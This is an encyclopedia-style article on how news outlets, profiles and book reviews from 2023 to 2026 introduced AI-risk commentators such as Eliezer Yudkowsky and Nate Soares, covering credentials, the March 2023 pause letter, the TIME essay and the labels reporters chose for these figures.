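# Press treatment of AI risk thinkers without conventional academic credentials

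## Who these thinkers are and what counts as a credential

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some of the people who publicly warn about it are senior computer scientists with the highest awards in their field. Others have neither a doctorate nor a university post. The best known of these, the American writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, never went to high school. He has argued for more than two decades that powerful AI will probably kill everyone.

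In March 2023, two public calls to stop training the largest AI systems appeared. Yudkowsky wrote one of them, and it came up at a White House press briefing. Journalists now had to explain briefly to a general audience who he was and why anyone should listen to him. The easiest way to do that is to cite a credential, formal evidence of qualification that others can check, such as a degree, an academic post or peer-reviewed publications. Yudkowsky has very few credentials, which is unusual even within his own institute.

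### Yudkowsky and Soares

Kevin Roose reports in a September 2025 New York Times profile that Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family in Chicago, left school after eighth grade because of chronic health problems and never went back. DT Next also ran the profile in India as *DoomsdAI*. TIME's profile (2023) states that he attended neither high school nor college. He taught himself computer science.

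In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and based in Berkeley, California. As a young man he wanted to build a general AI himself, but, Roose writes, the longer he studied the problem, the harder it looked to make such a system friendly to people. He turned to what researchers now call AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In April 2022 he announced that he no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time, and in 2023 MIRI shifted its effort from research to warning policymakers and the public.

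Nate Soares is MIRI's president and Yudkowsky's co-author on the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His record is more ordinary. On its staff page, *Our Team*, MIRI credits him with most of its early technical agenda and mentions a job as a software engineer at Google. Penguin's page for the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), adds Microsoft. Neither biography mentions his education. An encyclopedia article, *Nate Soares*, lists a Bachelor of Science in computer science and economics from George Washington University in 2011, citing a notice about area students in a local newspaper, the White River Valley Herald. That is thin documentation, but the notice dates from May 2011, three years before he joined MIRI, when nobody had much reason to embellish it.

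Between his computer science degree and MIRI, Soares worked as a research associate at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency, and wrote software for the National Defense University as a Defense Department contractor. He left Google for MIRI in 2014. That year he, Yudkowsky and two colleagues wrote a paper on corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares say the paper also introduced the term "AI alignment problem" for what they had been calling the friendly AI problem and others the control problem. In 2020 Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein published a peer-reviewed article on decision theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Because Soares has a degree, a story that presents him and Yudkowsky as two men without degrees is factually wrong.

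### Three ways to lack a credential

"No credentials" is a phrase that covers people in quite different positions.

Yudkowsky has no degree of any kind. Among the people reporters regularly quote on AI risk, he is the clearest example of someone without conventional academic credentials, and much of what critics and admirers say about lacking a degree is about him alone.

Soares has a degree but no doctorate or academic post. The same is true of Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, who joined the institute in 2012 after a master's in engineering at the University of Guelph in Canada. Bourgon also sits on the executive committee of the AI-NC3 project, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Malo Bourgon*. Like most engineers, both men made their careers outside universities after finishing a technical education.

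Other thinkers have conventional academic credentials, but not in the expected field. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, is a professor of physics at MIT. The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, is a professor of physics at the University of California, Santa Cruz. At MIRI, Scott Garrabrant holds a doctorate in mathematics from UCLA. Whether any of them is an outsider to AI depends on how the field is defined. Tegmark also belongs to an MIT centre for artificial intelligence and fundamental interactions, and Garrabrant's doctoral work applied theoretical computer science to a branch of mathematics.

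Of the people just named, only Yudkowsky never attended college. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon have no doctorate, but Garrabrant does. Neither Yudkowsky nor Garrabrant has a degree in computer science. Soares does, so he has more formal education than Garrabrant in the relevant subject, though less overall. The phrase "lacks credentials" hides these differences, and a reader who sees it will probably imagine the most extreme case.

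Working at MIRI does not show whether someone has conventional academic credentials. In 2024 its research staff included a mathematics graduate of the University of Vienna, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Southern California and a mathematician on leave from a doctoral programme at Berkeley. Outside MIRI, Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in AI alignment, holds a Berkeley doctorate. Readers can therefore learn little from Yudkowsky's schooling about the field he helped to start.

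### What Yudkowsky has in place of a degree

He has some academic publications. He and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the chapter on ethics in *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), and he contributed two chapters to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). Other chapters appeared with the scientific publisher Springer. The corrigibility paper appeared in the proceedings of a workshop at a 2015 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Book chapters are some evidence of academic standing, since they show that academics wanted his work in the book. They are weaker evidence than journal articles, because editors usually invite the contributors, while journals use anonymous referees.

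In print, "of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" looks much like "of Stanford University". For most of MIRI's staff it is the same kind of credential, because somebody there judged them and hired them. Yudkowsky founded MIRI, so his affiliation doesn't show that anyone else has judged him, except for what one can infer from other people continuing to fund and join it for a quarter of a century.

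The third thing is a following. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community blog, and the people who gathered around it and his other writing became known as rationalists. Roose describes rationalism as a loosely organised movement that pursues self-improvement through rigorous reasoning, and adds that some call it a religion. Yudkowsky's most effective recruiting tool was a Harry Potter fan fiction of more than 600,000 words. Roose says he routinely meets employees of top AI companies who admit, a little sheepishly, that it inspired their choice of career. Yudkowsky's influence has also had effects that would not appear on a CV. In 2010 he introduced the venture capitalist Peter Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, a London start-up that is now at the centre of Google's AI work. Thiel became its first major investor.

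Rationalists and effective altruists are overlapping but distinct groups. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks to do the most good through evidence and calculation, and its donors fund much of the work on AI risk. Some critics put both movements under the label TESCREAL, an acronym for seven ideologies that also include transhumanism (the wish to enhance humans with technology) and longtermism (the view that present choices should give heavy weight to the far future).

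*Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the author biography from his American publisher, Hachette Book Group, lists other things where a university would normally appear. They are a place on TIME's 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI, appearances on similar lists in The New York Times and The Washington Post, a talk on TED's main stage, interviews or discussion in several magazines, and close to 200,000 followers on X. Nearly all of this is press attention. It is good evidence that he is prominent, but a reporter who used it as evidence that he is right, or even qualified, would be relying on other reporters' earlier decisions.

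### The two calls of March 2023

The two appeals that brought AI risk into general news differed in authorship and in what they demanded, and they are easy to confuse.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), known here as the pause letter, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The letter's longer-term requests were fairly conventional: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*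 (2023) stressed that the request concerned a very small number of developers and did not cover other research or products already on the market.

Academics advised on this letter and signed it in large numbers. Institute staff wrote it in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) at the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. By 31 March the institute counted more than 1,500 professors among the signatories. The total reached 27,565 by early May, and Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, put it above 30,000 a year after the letter's date. These counts are a little uncertain, because someone had maliciously added false names before the launch and the institute vouched only for the signatories at the top of the list. Not every genuine signatory had expertise in AI, and the prominent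 names include a retired professor of chemical engineering and a children's book author.

Yudkowsky alone wrote the essay TIME published on 29 March 2023. He said that he respected those who had signed the pause letter and that a six-month pause would be better than nothing. He had declined to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He considered six months far too short because AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities, and making a superhuman system safe could easily take half as long. Engineers normally learn from their failures, he argued, but nobody would survive to learn from a failed first attempt at a superhuman system.

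Yudkowsky therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every graphics processor sold (the chips developers use to train AI), and cap the computing power anyone could use, lowering the cap over the years. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers took this as a proposal to use nuclear weapons. Two days later Yudkowsky denied this. He said he had meant the risk that a nuclear-armed state might retaliate, and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

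Soares, then MIRI's executive director, did sign the pause letter, so MIRI's two best-known figures disagreed about whether the milder document was worth signing. The complaint that the author has no degree applies only to the TIME essay, since Bengio and Russell helped shape the pause letter.

### The parts of a source introduction

News stories usually introduce a source with a label, a few words that identify the speaker. A label has up to three parts: a noun, an affiliation (the institute, company or movement to which the story ties the source) and an added detail. In TIME's author note, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the noun is "decision theorist", the affiliation is MIRI, and the added detail is that many regard him as a founder of his field.

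The noun is often the loosest part of a description, though it looks like the most factual. "Professor" names a post that a university can confirm. "Decision theorist" describes someone who studies how an agent ought to choose between actions, but no body decides who may use the title, so it fits a tenured philosopher and a self-taught writer equally well. "Researcher" and "expert" are looser still. Some nouns also express a judgment. Roose notes that "doomer", a word for a person who thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity, had become a term of abuse in Washington by 2025.

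Writers have the most freedom in choosing the added detail, because almost any true fact about a person will fit. TIME's 2023 profile of Yudkowsky calls him a "decision theorist", as its author note does, but the profile follows the noun with the fact that he did not attend high school or college, and only later in the sentence says that he helped to found AI alignment. Both texts are accurate, but a reader who saw only the opening words of each would get a different impression of him. The same detail can also support both praise and criticism within one passage. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer writes that Yudkowsky, "who never attended college, is no one's follower", using the missing degree to compliment his originality. Two sentences later, the interviewer uses the same history to explain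 what sounded like "the arrogance of the autodidact".

People who write their own introductions, or whose publishers write them, are just as free to choose what to mention. On the pause letter, the computer science professor Vincent Conitzer has eight awards and fellowships after his name, while the historian George Dyson appears as unaffiliated, with the titles of three books. Penguin identified two people who endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher Huw Price and the geneticist George Church, by their chairs at Cambridge and Harvard. It identified two others by things they had done, describing Daniel Kokotajlo as an OpenAI whistleblower and the lead author of *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might develop, and Scott Alexander as the founder of the blog Astral Codex Ten.

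## How news stories introduced them, 2023 to 2026

### Whom reporters quoted before 2023

Reporters covering AI relied on a few familiar names long before the two calls of March 2023. In 2019 J. Scott Brennen and three colleagues at Oxford measured this in the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* For Britain and the United States, they listed the 150 AI researchers with the most citations on Google Scholar. Then they counted how often 34 British and 80 American news outlets had mentioned each researcher between 1980 and September 2019. Ten people received 76.9% of all mentions of the British researchers, and ten received 70% of mentions of the American ones. More than half of the researchers on each list had never appeared in those outlets.

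Academic standing explained little of who got attention. The ten British researchers with the most academic citations had 7.5% of the mentions, and the ten Americans had 3.6%. Ties to industry mattered far more. By the study's estimate, British researchers attached to a company had on average 34.6 times as many mentions as those who were not, and Americans 20.6 times as many, though both figures are very uncertain. Company press offices may explain some of this gap, or companies may hire academics who are already well known. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* recounts Brennen's earlier finding that nearly 60% of British news articles on AI concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements.

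Of the twelve researchers with more than 30 mentions each, eleven had worked on a university faculty. Two of those eleven were philosophers, so reporters were already accepting people from outside computer science as authorities on AI. The sample included only people with academic email addresses, which excluded Yudkowsky, so the study can't measure how much space reporters gave to people outside universities.

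Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund later misreported the main result. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), they write that the ten "most cited" AI scholars take up 70% of the media space. Those ten were the people news outlets mentioned most, and they had less than a tenth of the academic citations in either country. The 70% is also a share of the mentions of 150 selected academics, and people outside that sample received an unknown amount of additional coverage.

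Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, and the share of warning language roughly tripled. Reported statements and leaders' titles also became more common. The researchers read this as a larger role for experts and politicians, although some of the new "statements" came from chatbots. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample predate ChatGPT, so its newsroom had to introduce many unfamiliar people quickly.

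### How "decision theorist" spread

TIME's author note described Yudkowsky as a "decision theorist" who led research at MIRI, had worked since 2001 on aligning artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), and was regarded as a founder of the field. Other outlets took up only the words "decision theorist."

Fox News shortened this to "a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute". Its story probably appeared on 31 March 2023 or soon after, because its reporters had already waited more than a day for the White House to comment on Thursday's briefing. The Latin Times used the same phrase in an undated story from about the same time and credited the New York Post with part of its account. The phrase most likely came from TIME's note, since both stories were about the essay TIME had just published, but either outlet could have copied it from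 a third. Some British technology journalists told the Reuters Institute that they reused quotations from other outlets' articles, and a two-word job description is even easier to reuse.

Both outlets kept "decision theorist" and the institute from TIME's note and cut the rest. This was a poor choice, because "decision theorist" does not tell a general reader that Yudkowsky works on AI, and the part they cut did. The Latin Times made up for this by calling him "an expert in artificial intelligence" in the photo caption and the opening sentence. That is a fair guess from the note, but a stronger claim. TIME had described how long Yudkowsky had worked on the problem and what other people thought of him, while the Latin Times asserted his expertise without giving a reason.

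The word "at" also made Yudkowsky sound like an employee whom an institute had vetted and hired. Neither outlet mentioned that he had founded it.

A Russian article on the website Hi-News, *Will Artificial Intelligence Destroy Us, and Why Do Some Scientists Think So?*, gave him still higher status. Sokovikova (2023) called him a specialist in artificial intelligence and then *uchyony*, a word for a scientist or scholar. In the same paragraph, she wrote that the pause letter's signatories included several winners of the Nobel Prize in computing. No such prize exists, and she presumably meant the Turing Award.

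### The White House exchange

Peter Doocy, Fox News' White House correspondent, raised AI late in the press briefing of 30 March 2023. According to the official White House transcript, he began with the pause letter. He described its signatories as a thousand of the world's smartest people and asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as they wanted. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, pointed to principles that the White House had published the previous October and to a "comprehensive process" already under way.

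Doocy then brought up the TIME essay without naming it or its author. He cited "an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" who believed that, without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die". "Would you agree that does not sound good?" he asked. Jean-Pierre and others laughed, and she remarked on his delivery. Doocy said it sounded crazy and asked whether it was. She repeated that there was a comprehensive process and added that the White House had seen "the letter" and understood the concerns.

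The transcript gives little support for reading the laughter as a judgment on Yudkowsky's standing. People laughed after Doocy's deadpan question, when nobody in the room had heard Yudkowsky's name or anything about his education. Nobody had laughed a minute earlier when Doocy cited the thousand signatories, but he had attributed only "profound risks" to them and had not made a joke of it. Because he changed the source, the claim and the tone together, it is impossible to tell which of them people were laughing at. Jean-Pierre answered both of his questions in much the same way.

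In the passage that Fox News reprinted, Yudkowsky wrote that many researchers, himself included, expected human extinction to be "the most likely result" of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions. In his question to Karine Jean-Pierre, Doocy turned this into a flat prediction of what would happen without an indefinite pause, though he presented only the last six words as a quotation, and those are Yudkowsky's. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, a story for The Independent, put the condition in quotation marks too, which attributed Doocy's paraphrase to Yudkowsky.

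Asher made two other mistakes. He dated the Thursday briefing to Friday, and he wrote that the White House had seen "the letter from the institute". The only institute his story had mentioned by then was MIRI, but the letter came from the Future of Life Institute, as Asher reports a few sentences later. The confusion began when Jean-Pierre answered a question about the essay with a remark about the letter, and it was easy to repeat because both organisations have "Institute" in their names.

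Doocy's question mentioned an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but gave no name, degree, post or publication, so only the institute's name supported the word "expert". It sounds like the name of a university laboratory or a government agency, and a listener would naturally assume that such a body employs experts in machine intelligence and has some way of choosing them. The listener had no means of knowing that this expert had founded the institute himself.

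Asher's article did little more to inform readers. He gave a short history of MIRI, including its move to Silicon Valley in 2005 and two past donors, Peter Thiel and Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. He did not name Yudkowsky. The line under the headline refers to "some AI experts", though that may include the letter's signatories.

Doocy's label was more specific than some others at the same briefing. Jean-Pierre had earlier defended new banking rules by saying that "experts" blamed the previous administration's deregulation for the recent bank failures, but she named no expert or institution. The reporter who challenged her replied that experts had been worried before the failures too, and nobody asked who the experts were.

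### How the letter's signatories fared that week

Reporters who wanted a source with conventional academic credentials that week could have quoted Bengio or Russell, who had both signed the pause letter. The Fox News, Latin Times and Independent stories mention neither.

Fox News introduced the Future of Life Institute's letter through the business leaders who signed it, "Tesla CEO Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and other tech giants", and later spoke of hundreds of innovators and experts. The Latin Times called them "tech visionaries". These labels describe the signatories by their companies and fame. Readers can easily confirm that Musk runs Tesla, but that is not a qualification in AI safety, and neither outlet explained why his opinion on the subject should count. Fox News did not mention the letter's organisers. The Latin Times and The Independent named the institute but did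 not say what it was or who ran it.

The reporters who didn't mention Yudkowsky's lack of a degree also left out other people's professorships. They were looking for names that readers would recognise, and where a person's name was unknown they used the name of an institute. They don't seem to have been trying to make an uncredentialed man look respectable.

Over time, news stories gave the signatories increasingly impressive labels. In 2026 the Kashmir Reader, reporting Sanders's complaints about congressional silence on AI, attributed the letter to "over 1,000 AI experts including Elon Musk", although some of the signatories were not AI experts.

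TIME introduced Yudkowsky differently in its September 2023 profile than it had with his essay in March. The profile calls him a "controversial AI theorist" and then mentions his lack of schooling. TIME was presenting a contributor in March and describing a public figure in September, and long profiles tend to give much more attention to a person's life story than news reports do.

### "AI expert" and its rivals in 2026

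In its newsletter of 19 March, MIRI (2026) reported that Yudkowsky and Soares had joined "other researchers" to brief Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, on the dangers of superintelligent AI, and that Sanders had released a video of the meeting. In *yams's shortform*, a post on LessWrong, yams listed the people in the video as "Eliezer, Nate, Daniel Kokotajlo, and Jeffrey Ladish", using only first names for Yudkowsky and Soares and describing none of the four.

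At a press conference on 25 March, Sanders vouched for such advisers by citing the view of "people who know a lot more about this issue than I do", according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. This claim is modest and hard to dispute, since it only requires the advisers to know more about the issue than a senator does.

In its coverage of a protest in San Francisco, the newsletter Understanding AI quoted David Krueger as a University of Montreal professor and Soares as co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It introduced Yudkowsky as Soares's co-author, who had started writing about catastrophic risks in the early 2000s, and called Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Bengio "legendary AI researchers". Soares was now identified by his book instead of by MIRI. The book has a clear advantage over "expert" as a label, since a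 reader can check that it exists and guess from the title what Soares thinks, though it is not evidence that he is right.

Others in Sanders's video had once worked for AI companies, and reporters mentioned this when introducing them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) introduced Ladish as a former security engineer at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and also described him arriving on stage on inline skates, in a muscle tank. The story called the members of his panel "experts" in talking to ordinary people about AI catastrophe, an unusually careful use of the word because it specified their area of expertise.

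A current or former job at a leading laboratory had become a credential. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* attributed that estimate in its headline to an "Anthropic safety researcher" who was leaving the company. Charles (2026), writing for the conservative site Townhall, called Jacob Coxon an "AI Insider" in the headline and an "AI expert" in the summary of *AI Insider Says 'Superintelligence' Could Wipe Out Humanity by 2030*. Working at an AI company is decent evidence that someone is an insider who has seen things the public has not, but it is decent evidence of an expert's understanding of those things only if the job involved the matter in dispute.

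Writers also differed in how they labelled academics. On 29 April Sanders held a panel with Max Tegmark, Krueger and two researchers from China. Broadband Breakfast's headline, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), called all four computer scientists, though the article correctly called Tegmark an MIT physicist. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who host a podcast critical of AI hype, discussed the event a few days later. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), they referred to "Future of Life Institute co-founder Max Tegmark and other x-riskers", meaning people worried about existential risk. Tegmark holds both positions, but the professorship makes him sound like an independent scientist, while the institute role makes him sound like a campaigner.

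### The coverage of autumn 2026

Another wave of stories followed in September, after Sanders announced legislation to ban superintelligence outright (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). He also called a private Senate briefing for 16 September. The summary of The Next Web's announcement, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), gives Hinton and Tegmark no label but describes the third guest as "Hugging Face investigator Ajeya Cotra". A reader cannot tell from those words alone whether Cotra works for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, or investigated something that happened there.

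In its coverage of the same event, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, introduced Hinton as a "Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist" who had quit Google to warn about AI. The description is true, but it presents even the strongest credential in this debate in a slightly misleading way, because his Nobel Prize was in physics.

Scripps News, which supplies local television stations across the United States, named no individuals in its headline, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026). The story's summary referred instead to "people in the artificial intelligence industry". Soares and Yudkowsky are researchers, but they are not part of that industry and have spent years campaigning against what it is doing.

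On 28 October Soares got the grandest label of the year, "AI Expert", in the headline of IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026). The headline omits his name and institute. The line beneath it names him and adds that "other experts" give lower estimates of the risk, which places him among the experts. The article then opens with his actual post, president of MIRI. A caption stored with the photograph calls him "Nick Soares". The retirement story was not entirely new, since TIME had reported in 2023 that MIRI did not match its employees' pension contributions because it expected AI to make ordinary retirement planning pointless.

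IBTimes UK's headline called Soares an "AI expert", a defensible description given his computer science degree and twelve years at MIRI, though IBTimes UK did not mention the degree. Townhall had already used the same term for a man known for having worked in the industry. Readers could not have told from the two headlines that the men's claims to expertise were quite different.

### Sixteen introductions side by side

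The introductions below come from web searches for coverage of the March 2023 appeals, Sanders's AI events and recent extinction warnings. They are not a representative sample, because free websites are over-represented and nothing comes from 2024 or 2025. The only autumn 2026 introduction of either MIRI author is from IBTimes UK, so the table cannot show how the largest newspapers described them by then. The last column records schooling only where it is part of the introduction.

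| Date | Outlet or speaker | Person | Noun | Affiliation | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 (date of essay) | TIME's author note | Yudkowsky | "decision theorist" | MIRI | None |
| 30 March 2023 | Doocy, White House briefing | Yudkowsky, unnamed | "expert" | MIRI | None |
| About 31 March 2023 | Fox News | Yudkowsky | "decision theorist" | MIRI | None |
| 1 April 2023 | Asher, The Independent | Yudkowsky, unnamed | "expert", quoting Doocy | MIRI | None |
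| Spring 2023 (estimated) | Latin Times | Yudkowsky | "expert in artificial intelligence", "decision theorist" | MIRI | None |
| 5 September 2023 | Sokovikova, Hi-News | Yudkowsky | AI specialist, scientist (translated) | None | None |
| September 2023 | TIME, profile | Yudkowsky | "AI theorist", "decision theorist" | MIRI, as founder | No high school or college |
| Spring 2026 | Understanding AI | Soares | "co-author" | His book | None |
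| 19 April 2026 | The Philadelphia Inquirer | Ladish | "former security engineer" | Anthropic | None |
| 29 April 2026 | Broadband Breakfast | Tegmark | "physicist" | MIT | None |
| 4 May 2026 | Bender and Hanna | Tegmark | "co-founder" | Future of Life Institute | None |
| 9 September 2026 | Charles, Townhall | Coxon | "AI Insider", "AI expert" | None | None |
| 10 September 2026 | Stan, The Next Web | Cotra | "investigator" | Hugging Face (unclear) | None |
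| September 2026 | Common Dreams | Hinton | "computer scientist" | Google, formerly | None, but a Nobel Prize |
| 17 September 2026 | Brown, Scripps News | Unnamed group | "researchers" | AI industry | None |
| 28 October 2026 | IBTimes UK | Soares | "AI Expert" | MIRI | None |

Only one of the sixteen introductions mentions education. Reporters normally introduce people by what they do or have won, and leave education out unless it is surprising. They didn't mention Hinton's or Tegmark's degrees either, so the omission is weak evidence of leniency towards Yudkowsky. The more serious omission is that only one of the seven introductions of Yudkowsky, in TIME's profile, mentions that he founded MIRI. Nothing in the other six would correct a reader who took the institute's name as a sign of outside approval.

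## How profiles and book reviews used their life stories

Profiles and book reviews can cover a source's life from childhood, while news reports have room for only a few words about it. Writers of these longer pieces have repeatedly described Yudkowsky's schooling, his fiction and his hats. Some presented these details as reasons to listen to him, others as reasons not to.

### John Horgan's interview

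John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky for Scientific American before ChatGPT existed. Horgan calls him a "stubbornly original theorist of intelligence" and counts "the arrogance of the autodidact" as part of his charm. He says one of Yudkowsky's essays helped him understand Bayes's theorem, or at least gave him the illusion of understanding it. He also admits that an earlier conversation, in 2008, went badly because he had mistaken Yudkowsky for a disciple of the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

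Horgan still found the ideas preposterous. But he was equally astonished by the beliefs of another smart person, Francis Collins, a geneticist and then director of the National Institutes of Health, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. Horgan made this comparison despite Collins's distinguished scientific career, so he would probably have judged Yudkowsky's ideas the same way if Yudkowsky had a degree.

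Yudkowsky himself supplied two of the descriptions that later writers used, decision theorist and writer of fan fiction. When Horgan asked what he tells people at parties, Yudkowsky said that he calls himself a decision theorist or a cofounder of MIRI, or, if it isn't that kind of party, talks about his fiction. He was using "decision theorist" years before TIME printed it.

In the most useful exchange, Horgan asked why he was wrong to have called the Singularity, the supposed point at which AI improves itself far beyond human intelligence, an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was trying to forecast facts "by psychoanalyzing people", which he said never works. Some people will be escapist whatever the truth about computer science, he argued, so finding escapists among the believers reveals very little. To find out whether there are goblins in the closet,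 he said, you have to open it and look. He pointed out, for example, that chess programs had passed the human level without any sign of diminishing returns, and that nerve fibres carry signals at about a millionth of the speed of light, which makes it unlikely that the brain is close to a physical limit.

His reply rests on Bayes's theorem, the rule for how far evidence should shift a belief. The new odds on a claim are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true to the probability if it is false. If a man with a horror of death would preach AI doom whether or not AI was dangerous, that ratio is one, and his preaching should not change anyone's belief about the danger.

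A speaker's psychology matters to anyone relying on the speaker's word, so "never works" is still too strong. Suppose a reader gives AI doom a 10% chance, and thinks a careful expert would warn of it with 80% probability if the danger were real and 20% if it were not. The warning multiplies the odds by four and raises the reader's estimate to about 31%. If the reader then learns that this expert would have given the same warning in any case, the estimate should drop back to 10%. Dropping further, say to 2%, would require some reason to think AI is safe, which the expert's life story can't provide. Biography can therefore cancel the weight of a person's testimony, but it doesn't affect the strength of their arguments.

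### Kevin Roose's profile

Roose's profile appeared on 12 September 2025 under the headline "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down", which Currier (2025) reproduces in a blog post. Roose calls Yudkowsky Silicon Valley's version of a "doomsday preacher" and begins with their first meeting, when Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill him at 99.5%.

Roose writes that some people dismiss Yudkowsky as an extremist or a crank, but that his influence on the industry is undeniable. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credits Yudkowsky with a critical part in the company's founding and has suggested he might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. Roose also credits Yudkowsky with part of Google's success in AI, because he introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel. This influence justifies a profile in a large newspaper, but it is an odd endorsement of his views, since Altman and DeepMind's founders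 went on to build the technology he wants to shut down.

Roose mentions the schooling briefly and without comment, then turns to the science fiction Yudkowsky read instead and the Extropians, an online group of futurists he spent time with. The sharpest remark about the young Yudkowsky comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who met him when Yudkowsky was a teenager and recalls that he seemed to think he was the only person on the planet smart enough to create a general AI. Readers may fairly remember this when Yudkowsky, at 46, announces that doom is nearly certain, because it is much better evidence of how he judges his own abilities than whether he finished school.

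Roose disagrees with Yudkowsky about AI, and none of his reasons depends on Yudkowsky's life story. He asked Yudkowsky whether progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, had made control more likely. Yudkowsky compared this to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed anyone's mind about rocks falling off cliffs. That is more a confident analogy than an answer, since nobody has observed a superintelligence the way physicists have observed falling rocks. Roose puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 10% and sees essentially no prospect of a treaty that would stop development.

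He does count one biographical fact in Yudkowsky and Soares's favour, that they have been thinking about AI risk for far longer than most people. This is weak evidence that could point either way. The Guardian's reviewer, in a passage Currier quotes, thought such a long preoccupation might reflect either monomania or unusual thoroughness.

Yudkowsky did not want a profile. Roose reports that he thinks rational people should care about ideas, not personalities, and that he agreed partly because he hoped it might win others to the cause. But he expected to be judged as a personality and was already managing his image. For the book tour, he had trimmed a beard of "rabbinical length" and replaced his golden top hat with a newsboy cap, a change he attributed to "observer feedback". He had also removed an erotic fantasy novel from Amazon after a fan warned that it might put readers off. Roose includes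 all this along with details of his love life. These details make the profile more fun to read, but they don't make his warnings more or less reliable.

### One book, many labels

Writing about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in The Washington Post, Grace Byron introduced "philosopher and computer scientist Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-writer, Nate Soares". The Las Vegas Review-Journal kept the sentence in its excerpt, *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* Byron gave the more academic title to the wrong man, since Soares is the one with the computer science degree and the article in a philosophy journal.

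Byron later calls both men "certainly experts in their field", and in the same sentence compares the book to a disgruntled letter from "two aggrieved patriarchs". Book Marks, a site that gathers reviews, includes that sentence in *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025). Although Byron considered them experts, he found the book's instructions vague, its arguments belabored and its predictions unevenly convincing.

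Other reviewers' labels did not predict whether they liked the book. William Galston, a Wall Street Journal columnist, gave Yudkowsky the respectful label "AI researcher and writer" in *AI Doomsayer* (2025), a column whose summary described some critics' alarmism as excessive. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* calls him a "rationalist gadfly", but its reviewer also stresses how many industry insiders share the fear and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a 25% chance of things going really badly. The trade magazines used job titles, with Publishers Weekly calling the pair co-leaders of MIRI and Kirkus Reviews calling one its co-founder and the other its president.

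The Spectator alone described Yudkowsky in at least three ways. *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* (World edition, September 2025) first calls him "a researcher" and then the leading prophet of AI doom. It mentions his fedora, gold hat and fan fiction, and ends by calling the book important. *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* calls him "a combative autodidact" and a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction. The summary line above James Ball's hostile review, *The end is nigh* (October 2025), calls the two authors "AI aficionados".

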